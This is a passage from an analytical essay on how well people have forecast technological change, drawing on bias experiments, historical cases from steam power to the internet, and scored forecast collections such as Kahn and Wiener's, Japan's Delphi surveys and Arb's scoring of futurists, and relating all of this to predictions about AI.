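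People's attitudes to a technology also depend on when they first encountered it. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, ran four studies with 2,454 American adults. In the first, they described an unfamiliar technology and varied only its reported age. Participants rated it more favourably when told it was older than they were. In the other three, a person's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. So adults today may see AI as more harmful than people who grow up with it will. The studies measured approval, though, rather than how important people thought a technology was. A person can dislike AI and think it will change everything, or be so used to electricity that they forget how much depends on it.

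### How the biases combine

These biases push in different directions, so a person who has two of them can overrate a technology at one time and underrate it at another. Suppose a firm expects to launch a product in 12 months, but the work runs late in the same proportion as the Waterloo theses and the launch takes about 20 months. The product starts with 1,000 users, and the number doubles every four months. The firm's forecaster assumes that the product will launch on time and then gain 1,000 users every four months.

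| Months from now | Users forecast | Actual users |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 24 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 28 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 32 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| 36 | 7,000 | 16,000 |

A critic who checked after two years would correctly say that the firm had exaggerated. A year later, the forecast is less than half of the real number. With slower growth or a longer delay, the forecast could stay too high for many years. Naming the biases is therefore not enough to determine whether a particular claim about AI is too high or too low. That depends on which biases the speaker has, how strong they are and how far ahead the speaker is forecasting.

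### From the laboratory to AI

There is very little direct experimental evidence about AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) comes closest. Its participants made choices, then predicted what generative AI would choose, and they tended to expect the AI to choose as they had. The researchers compare this mistake with projection bias. The finding is about how people understand current AI systems, and it doesn't show whether they misjudge the speed of progress. No published experiment seems to have tested exponential growth bias or the end-of-history illusion in forecasts of AI.

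Other writers have assumed that the biases carry over to AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth, but doesn't test this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the designers of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, deliberately made progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, and that the faster pace turned out to be more accurate than their expectations. This anecdote is consistent with exponential growth bias, but the experience of a few designers is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

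*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Simple extrapolation of trends has sometimes been more accurate than their forecasts. Exponential growth bias can't be the whole explanation, because a benchmark score can't exceed 100% and so can't keep doubling for long.

In most of the growth experiments, researchers choose the growth rule and often tell participants what it is, so there is a correct answer. People judging a real technology aren't given a rule, and the trend can change. Schonger and Sele note that most exponential processes eventually meet limits, and that a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, may describe the long run better.

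A bend in a growth curve can be very hard to see coming. Suppose that a quantity again doubles in its first four months but follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20 times its starting size. After eight months it stands at 3.8, compared with 4 under unlimited doubling. Most real measurements are too noisy to show that difference. After two years it stands at about 16, compared with 64 under unlimited doubling. A person with the average accuracy that Levy and Tasoff measured would also have predicted 16. That answer counts as a serious error in the laboratory, but here it is almost exactly right, and the answer from perfect compounding is four times too high.

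Researchers disagree about whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially. The evaluation organisation METR has argued that they have been since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February and found that the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed. They present this as a sign that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast of their own. New data can test the claim fairly quickly, because an ordinary logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling and can't double again after that. If the measured quantity doubled twice more, that would rule out a past inflection point but not a later one.

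## Past technological shifts as contemporaries saw them

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines entered commercial use. Smith had known Watt in Glasgow and even described an older steam engine in the book, but he gave no hint that steam would transform the economy. Historians often cite him as a brilliant observer who lived through an epochal change without noticing it. People expected too much of other technologies, and several inventors and scientists badly misjudged work in their own fields, where they were the leading experts. These cases are less controlled than experiments, but they show what people thought about real technologies.

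### The Industrial Revolution

In a 1976 essay, the economist Charles Kindleberger looked for signs of the Industrial Revolution in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) and found very few. Smith's best-known example of manufacturing is a small pin workshop, and he paid little attention to cotton, which was about to become the fastest-growing industry. But there wasn't much to see yet, since Richard Arkwright had set up his first water-powered spinning mill only five years before the book came out.

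The leading economists' long-run expectations are harder to excuse. Smith thought that a country would stop advancing once it had all the riches that its soil, climate and position allowed, and that wages and profits there would probably be very low. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population, if nothing checked it, would double every 25 years, while food production could at best grow by the same fixed amount in each period. After 225 years the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10. Great Britain's population actually grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, and people were better fed at the end of the century. David Ricardo, writing in 1817, expected a growing population to push farming onto worse land, which would raise food prices and reduce profits until investment stopped.

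The economic historian E. A. Wrigley argued in *Continuity, Chance and Change* (1988) that these economists' theory of growth ruled out an industrial revolution. Food, wool, timber, firewood and fodder for horses all came from the land, and the supply of land was fixed. The theory therefore described every economy until then well, but it failed because coal was a new source of heat, and later motion, that did not use up fields or forests. This resembles Danto's point about missing concepts. French writers used the term "industrial revolution" as early as 1799, and Friedrich Engels used it in German in 1845, but it became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884.

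Growth was also slow enough for people at the time to miss. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that income per head in Britain roughly doubled between 1760 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts later revised that estimate sharply downwards, and he and Knick Harley defended the lower figures in 1992.

| Yearly growth of income per head | Deane and Cole | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.52% | 0.17% |
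| 1800–1830 | 1.61% | 0.52% |
| Total rise, 1760–1830 | about 99% | about 25% |

On Crafts's figures, income per head rose by only about 7% in the forty years after 1760. One bad harvest could hide that.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that the most important changes don't show up in national averages. An industry that makes up 2% of the economy and grows by 10% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to national growth, even if it is transforming a whole county. Britain used about 5 million pounds of raw cotton a year around 1780 and more than 50 million by 1800, and people in Lancashire could see the effects for themselves.

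Many people who lived through the Industrial Revolution noticed how much it was changing. From 1811 the Luddites broke textile machines that they blamed for lower wages and lost work. The magistrate and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that nobody could contemplate the last thirty years of British manufacturing without "wonder and astonishment". In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his book conceding that machinery could harm workers. In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay imagined that by 1930 Britain and Ireland would have fifty million people, better fed and housed than in his own day, with machines not yet invented in every house. He expected readers to think him insane, but the population in 1930 was about 49 million.

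Macaulay had no better theory than Ricardo, but he saw a long record of improvement and no reason for it to stop. This outside view happened to work. Contemporaries noticed the Industrial Revolution and argued fiercely about its machines, but the best theorists of the time missed how far the change could go.

### Electricity in factories

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of a diffusion lag, the delay between a technology working and its effects showing across the economy. His 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" compared electrification with the spread of computers. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. According to *The Dynamo, the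 Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share of factory power reached 50% around 1920.

A straight line from zero in 1881 through 5% in 1899 reaches about 11% in 1920. So even perfect measurements in 1899 would have been a poor guide to the next twenty years.

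David attributed the delay to factories having to change their whole layout. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the work on several floors to keep every machine close to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this substitution yielded almost no measurable gain in productivity. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed the heavy shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest.

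Most owners had good reasons to wait. Their old buildings still worked, and tearing them down early would have wasted money. Electricity was also expensive until large power companies spread, and engineers and managers needed years to learn what the new layout could do. Productivity growth in American manufacturing did not accelerate until the 1920s, and David found that the growth in electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

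He then noted that 1990 was about twenty years after the first microprocessors, just as 1900 was about twenty years after the first power stations. Only about 10% of firms used computers in 1990, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his paper. The comparison suggested that people disappointed in computers should be patient.

Critics replied that the spread of electricity and of computers had little in common, and David defended the comparison with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. But he never treated forty years as a fixed rule, and *Computer and Dynamo*, the longer version of his argument, stresses that such transitions depend on contingent events and on the path taken.

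Other technologies had lags of different lengths. Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam contributed little to British productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most after 1850, more than seventy years after Watt's first commercial engines. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and adopted newer ones sooner. This is decent evidence that lags are common and have been shrinking, but it doesn't show how long the next one will be. The figures also measure different things, since a country can adopt a technology decades before productivity responds.

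### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

David was trying to explain a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had described in *The New York Times Book Review* in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity had grown by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but only about half as fast since then, even though businesses were buying enormous numbers of computers.

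Growth then returned to nearly 3% a year between about 1995 and 2004, and many economists gave information technology much of the credit. This seemed to support the view that the gains had just needed time to appear. But growth fell back afterwards, just as the internet and smartphones were spreading, so the paradox went away for only about a decade.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later proposed the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to retrain its staff, reorganise its work and write new software. These are investments, but official statistics mostly don't count them as output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it assigns 10 of them to redesigning the work. Output drops to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign succeeds and all 100 workers make 1.3 units each, output rises to 130. A chart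 of measured productivity would dip and then climb, like the letter J. After adjusting for this hidden investment in computer hardware and software, the three economists estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

The mechanism is plausible, but people can misuse it. A firm whose redesign fails also goes through the dip, and then returns to 100 units. Weak productivity in the early years is therefore about equally likely whether or not a technology will pay off, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Disappointing early statistics are not a good sign for a technology, and are at most a slightly bad one. The same is true of the small effects that economists have measured from AI so far.

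### Nuclear power and the automation alarm

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant nuclear fission or fusion, which was then being researched in secret. Fission reactors turned out to be expensive to build. Their share of the world's electricity peaked at a little over 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%.

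In the same sentence as his prediction of electricity "too cheap to meter," Strauss said that the next generation would live much longer, would travel by air quickly and with little danger, and would know great regional famines only from history. Air travel did become extremely safe and lives did get longer, but the worst famine of the century began in China five years after he spoke. C. Guy Suits, who ran research at General Electric, had said in the early 1950s that atomic power was a costly way to get energy and would probably remain so for a long time. The industry therefore had better information than Strauss gave his audience.

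Ten years later, a group of American intellectuals sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They described revolutions in weapons, in human rights and in what they called cybernation, which drew the most attention. They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labour. Since jobs would no longer distribute income, they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

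American unemployment was about 5% when the signatories wrote in 1964 and fell to 3.5% by 1969. Factories employed more people in 1979 than in 1964. A national commission reported in 1966 that technology eliminated particular jobs rather than work as a whole, and that weak demand explained most of the recent unemployment. The commission had the same facts as the signatories, and it was right about the following decades.

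The memorandum was plainly wrong as a description of the 1960s, but it set no date for its largest claims, so those may prove early rather than wrong. If machines do take over most paid work, some people will say the signatories were right. Even then, a forecast that can be sixty or more years early is little use for planning.

### Two dismissals of the internet

The best-known underestimates of new technology concern the internet. In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in *Newsweek* that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and no computer network would change the way government works. He also mocked the prediction that people would soon buy books over the internet, though Amazon began selling them online that July.

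Stoll had used computer networks for two decades and had become famous for tracking down a hacker. His article listed real defects, such as unreliable information, poor search tools and the lack of a safe way to pay. His mistake, which he cheerfully admitted in 2010, was to treat these defects as permanent, when each gave somebody a reason to start a company to fix it. Some of his complaints still hold, including those about loneliness and the flood of unedited opinion.

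In June 1998, the economist Paul Krugman predicted in the business magazine *Red Herring* that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. About a billion people were online by 2005. Krugman later said he had been trying to be provocative rather than to forecast carefully.

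Krugman's prediction about the economy is harder to judge than it looks, because the verdict depends on which effects of the internet are counted. American productivity growth slowed at almost exactly the date he gave, and some economists think most of the internet's boost to productivity was over by then. But nobody credits the fax machine with such a boost, and the internet's effects on news, politics and friendship hardly appear in productivity figures.

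### Builders who misjudged their own work

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argued that an important technology can seem decades away even to its builders until just before it arrives. He gave three examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, called energy from the atom "moonshine" in 1933. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The original records partly support these examples.

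There are three versions of Wilbur Wright's 1901 remark about human flight. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* quotes his speech in Paris in November 1908, in which he recalled saying that people would not fly for fifty years. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered him saying "not within a thousand years". Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so the first two versions roughly agree. The brothers gave all three accounts after they had succeeded, when a gloomy prediction made their story better.

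When Wilbur made his forecast, the brothers' new glider had just produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they went home thinking their experiments had failed. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they were almost ready to give up when the engineer Octave Chanute invited them to speak in Chicago, and preparing the talk made Wilbur go back over everything they had learned. His forecast reflected how he felt after a bad summer, and within weeks he had good reasons to revise it.

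Wilbur told his Paris audience that the experience had stopped him from making predictions, but he had made one in January of that year. In a letter now titled *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), he forecast that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years. The First World War proved him right several times over, but lists of past predictions leave this one out.

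Outsiders did worse, since many failed to recognise an invention that already existed. The Spectator (August 1908) reported that people in France had generally not believed the news of the Wrights' flights until Wilbur flew figures of eight at Le Mans, more than four years after the first powered flight.

Rutherford's case is weaker as evidence of bad judgement. Yudkowsky describes him as dismissing energy from atomic fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. *Advent calendar #23* (2011) recounts that *The Times* reported him as saying that a single collision might release much more energy than the proton supplied, but that nobody could expect to gain energy on average. He was right about the average. Each proton carried up to 0.7 million electronvolts, and splitting a lithium atom released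 about 17 million. To break even, about one proton in 25 would have had to split an atom, and far fewer than one in a million did.

Rutherford also limited the claim to the means and knowledge of the day, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. Two days later, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) left out those limits and told readers in New Zealand that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called such expectations "the merest moonshine", but the same page predicted that the neutron, which made the chain reaction possible, would prove a very powerful tool for research. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford foresaw atomic weapons and deliberately played down the prospect, which is possible but hard to prove.

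Even with its limits, the remark gave a mistaken impression of the future. That same September, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction while crossing a London street.

The story about Fermi comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), published after his death. In early 1939 Szilard asked his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he put at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

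Ten per cent was a reasonable estimate at the time. A chain reaction requires each fission to release more than one new neutron on average, and a physicist who talked to Szilard that January recalls in a Web of Stories interview that nobody yet knew whether it did. Fermi helped run the experiments that settled the question within about two months. A 10% forecast of something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is terrible, but when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, one in ten of them happen. Yudkowsky adds that he believes Fermi a year later spoke of a fifty-year wait, but admits that he lost the citation.

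The more useful lesson in the story, Rabi's, is that Fermi and Szilard could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about what to do. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and preparing for it.

### The argument about fire alarms

Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did so when they were with two actors who ignored it. When three real participants were together, five of the eight groups didn't react at all. Yudkowsky thinks people worry about looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps by making it socially acceptable to leave. He argues that no event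 before AGI will make it acceptable to react to AI in the same way, because people will be able to explain away every advance.

Besides history, he argues that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else is judging with outdated knowledge. Researchers also seem to judge a task by how hard it is with today's tools, and tools improve. At one conference, he asked a panel of AI experts who thought AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named putting away dishes without breaking any, and the other doubted that accuracy on a test of understanding pronouns would rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. A new method reached about 70% within months, and systems reached about 90% in 2019, around the time the two years ran out, so the second forecast may have narrowly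 held.

A reader's comment on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* shows that forecasts like Wright's need not be mistakes. If a person rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if a breakthrough has a 2% chance of coming in any given year, the expected wait stays at 50 years until the breakthrough comes. A forecaster who says "fifty years" is then correct each time, as long as she also gives a 4% chance to the next two years. Her listeners would be wrong to take that average to mean that nothing will happen soon.

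Evidence usually accumulates before a breakthrough, though, as it doesn't before a roll of the dice. Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar objection to the essay. She agrees that embarrassment makes people too relaxed about risks, and she is agnostic about whether AI will have a fire alarm, but she doubts that people need one. Even real fire alarms often fail to clear a building. Concern about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering grew gradually, as a few people spoke up early, others investigated and the evidence improved. People can act at any of the many stages between a vague worry and proof.

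Grace better explains how groups usually change their minds, but her examples show only that gradual concern can work, not that it works fast enough. Less than four years after Fermi put the chance of a uranium chain reaction at 10%, there was a working reactor. Because the work was secret, most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima.

### Amara's law

Many people sum up this history with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. The date he first said it is uncertain, and the idea was already in circulation. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a very similar "modern maxim" about what people can do in one year and in five or ten.

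The cases above fit it rather badly.

| Case | Short-run expectation | Long-run expectation | Does the law fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution, leading economists | Roughly right | Far too low | Half |
| Electricity in factories | Too high for anyone who expected quick gains | Too low on a straight line | Probably |
| Nuclear power, Strauss | Too high | Too high so far | No |
| Automation, 1964 memorandum | Too high | Not yet clear | Half at most |
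| Internet, Stoll and Krugman | Too low | Too low | No |
| Aeroplane, Wilbur Wright in 1901 | Too low | Too low | No |
| Nuclear chain reaction, Fermi in 1939 | Too low | No forecast | No |

Investors in internet companies would fit the first half of the law, since the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. People therefore both overrated and underrated the internet within a five-year period.

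The law also doesn't define "short" and "long", so its supporters can nearly always find dates that fit. And people usually quote it about technologies that succeeded, whereas those who expected great things from airships or supersonic passenger jets were too optimistic in the long run as well.

A different pattern may fit these cases better. Wright and Fermi underestimated how soon something would work at all. Strauss and *The Triple Revolution* overestimated how quickly a working technology would become cheap and change ordinary life. A single successful experiment can show that a technology works, but its effects on prices and daily life depend on thousands of firms rebuilding and retraining. If the pattern is real, people should expect surprises about what AI can do and delays in its effects. The evidence is thin, because it consists of seven cases that writers picked for being striking.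 Stoll and Krugman also don't fit the pattern, because they underestimated the spread of a network that already worked.

The journalist Tom Vanderbilt argued in Nautilus' *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* (2015) that people exaggerate the importance of new devices and miss changes in behaviour. His example is a 1960s film about the office of the future, which predicted machines such as the fax fairly accurately but showed no women in the office. He also cites the historian David Edgerton's observation that the world got more power from coal around 2000 than in 1900. Another of his sources, the economist Robert Fogel, claimed that America would have been almost as rich with canals and ships instead of railways. Fogel's claim started a long dispute among economic historians, so even a century of hindsight hasn't settled how much railways mattered.

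### Why anecdotes cannot give a frequency

Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* is a typical list of failed forecasts. It includes Lord Kelvin's claim that flying machines were impossible, a 1903 *New York Times* editorial estimating that they would take one million to ten million years to develop, and Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away. Because such lists are selective, a reader could easily conclude from this one that experts nearly always underrate new technology, and from an equally short list of promises about flying cars that they nearly always overrate it.

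Suppose people published 10,000 predictions about aviation, and an editor wants to list five that were badly wrong. If 5% were badly wrong, the editor can choose from 500, and if 50% were, from 5,000. The editor could find five striking mistakes either way, so readers can learn almost nothing from the list about how accurate forecasters were overall.

Retelling makes the problem worse because the versions that spread tend to be the most extreme. Wilbur's brother later remembered his estimate of fifty years as a thousand, and within days people were repeating Rutherford's remark without its qualifications. People forget sensible, correct forecasts, such as those in the 1966 report on automation, because they make dull stories.

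Wilbur's remark shows that a leading expert can be two years from success and not know it, so AGI isn't necessarily distant just because leading researchers say it is. But Yudkowsky wrote that this happens "very often", and three cases can't support a claim about frequency, however well documented they are. Measuring how often experts are wrong, and in which direction, requires a set of forecasts chosen without knowing how they turned out.

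## How past forecasts of technology scored

Several researchers have scored whole collections of old technology forecasts, including obscure ones. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else, and general technical knowledge helped slightly at best. People were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than at predicting the technology itself. This is a reason to be less confident in claims of epochal change, which are mostly about effects.

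### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one:

| Rating | Meaning |
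|---|---|
| 1 | A remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Not yet |
| 4 | Wrong |
| 5 | "What were they thinking?" |

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

This rule is strict enough that a forecast fails if seven judges give it a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, for an average of 2.125. An obvious prediction that came true could therefore fail because one judge was doubtful, while a surprising one had some 1s to offset a 3. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper, but guesses that another method would give much the same overall picture.

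The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field reached 50%. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, reached a similar view of the Hudson Institute's work without scoring it. He argued that anyone in 1966 who extended the recent pace of change in transport, materials and medicines would have expected far too much, and that electronics was the only large area where they would have expected too little.

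Kahn and Wiener were also very confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. If they gave each one a 92% chance, then with 45% coming true, their Brier score would be about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. They wrote elsewhere in the book that they weren't trying to predict particular events. But Muehlhauser notes that they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would bet at roughly even odds, so they must have thought the first hundred were much more likely.

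Muehlhauser still finds it hard to say how good a 45% hit rate is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred innovations. Without that comparison, the score could reflect skill on hard questions or poor judgement on easy ones.

### Large collections of forecasts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) pooled forecasts from many sources and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts. But asking experts produced the most forecasts of events that actually happened. Experts therefore seem better at judging whether something will happen, while trends are a better guide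 to when.

Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest. The data didn't show why, but it was possibly because people had been measuring the price and speed of computers for decades. This may also make quantitative methods look better than they are, since a forecaster can only extend a trend that somebody has recorded, and steady trends are probably easier to forecast by any method.

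Carie Mullins, one of the researchers, wrote a longer account in 2012 for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. In it, she warns against forecasts that lack dates, measures and testable events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is surprising given that Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic, and it doesn't fit the planning fallacy. Part of the explanation may be that nobody can measure exactly how far off a forecast date was until the event happens. Human hibernation, for example, hasn't happened yet, so the size of the error in its forecast is unknown.

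Military forecasts seem to have done well. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, assessed several authors' forecasts from the 1990s for 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high". Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, which resembles Albright's result for computers. However, armed forces pay to develop the technologies they expect to need, so some of these forecasts may have helped bring about what they predicted.

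### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has surveyed many experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1970. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now runs these surveys, which use the Delphi method. Researchers at RAND developed this method after the Second World War to collect expert opinion through repeated questionnaires instead of a meeting (National Academies, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). Experts answer separately, so a senior or talkative person can't dominate. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and ask the same questions again, and each expert can change their answers.

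Suppose five experts expect a working artificial kidney in 2032, 2034, 2035, 2040 and 2060. The organisers tell them that the middle answer is 2035. The expert who said 2060 may keep that date because they know of an obstacle the others missed, or may decide it was too cautious and move to 2042.

NISTEP's invitation to its twelfth survey (2024) describes about 836 topics looking ahead to 2055, with two rounds of questions for the same respondents. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, by Yokoo and Koshiba, reports that repeating the questions in the tenth survey brought opinions closer together, especially about dates. The forecast dates for about 20% of the topics moved two or three years later. Closer agreement doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate, since people may move towards the middle answer simply because it is in the middle.

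About twenty years after each of the first five surveys, panels of experts sorted the topics into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
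| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

People usually quote the overall figure of about 70%, which includes topics that were only partly realised. The share of topics fully realised averages 19% across the five surveys. Both are correct, and the choice between them matters more than any difference between surveys.

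The surveys looked up to 30 years ahead, so some topics weren't yet due when the panels judged them. But a topic could count as realised even if it arrived many years later than the experts expected. The share of topics fully realised fell from each survey to the next. According to NISTEP, later surveys contained more topics in basic science, which may explain some of the fall.

Some topics are hard to judge even decades later. For *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the institute's researchers re-examined the surveys of the 1990s, searching public sources for evidence that topics had been realised. They then had to poll experts about the topics they couldn't settle objectively.

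### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics often reply that past thinkers were hopeless at predicting the future. To test this, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their novels, so he wasn't choosing people who had become famous by being right.

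Arb gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and found hundreds of predictions. It scored each one as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). It also offered readers $5 for each entry they got it to correct. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right, and Heinlein about 35%.

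In a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky concluded that the record of futurists seems "fine". He was impressed by Asimov's correct predictions but not by Heinlein's, such as the prediction that nobody would invent time travel. He argued that far more work has gone into today's AI forecasts than into the two writers' casual predictions, and that even a success rate like Asimov's, or possibly Heinlein's, would be enough to take the claims about AI seriously.

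The programmer Dan Luu (2022) found much lower accuracy. He took futurists from a Wikipedia list and scored their predictions as written. The best of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, got 10% right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the roughly half of his book that Luu read. Several other futurists' predictions were too vague to score.

Luu objected that Karnofsky had repeatedly rounded up. Karnofsky left out Arb's middle category, which included near misses, while Luu counted a near miss as a miss. If 40 of 100 predictions are right, 20 nearly right and 40 wrong, the hit rate is 50% when the near misses are left out and 40% when they count as wrong. Luu also wouldn't have scored a prediction that something "may well" happen, which Arb had marked as right, because nothing could prove it wrong. He accepted that even after such corrections the three novelists did much better than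 the futurists he had assessed.

Luu thinks accurate predictors know their subjects deeply. His example is the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. This seems to contradict Wise, who found that specialists had no advantage. Wise's evidence is better on this point, because Luu chose his successful predictors from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison.

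A high score can also come from choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who made extreme claims. That takes good judgement, but as Luu points out, someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

Luu is right that Karnofsky's figures are generous, which makes them a weak basis for trusting forecasts about AI. But Karnofsky was asking whether thoughtful people can foresee anything of the distant future at all, while Luu was asking whether people could rely on these predictions as written. A hit rate of 35–50% on vague predictions is too low to rely on, but it is fairly encouraging evidence that some foresight is possible.

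### Ray Kurzweil's many scores

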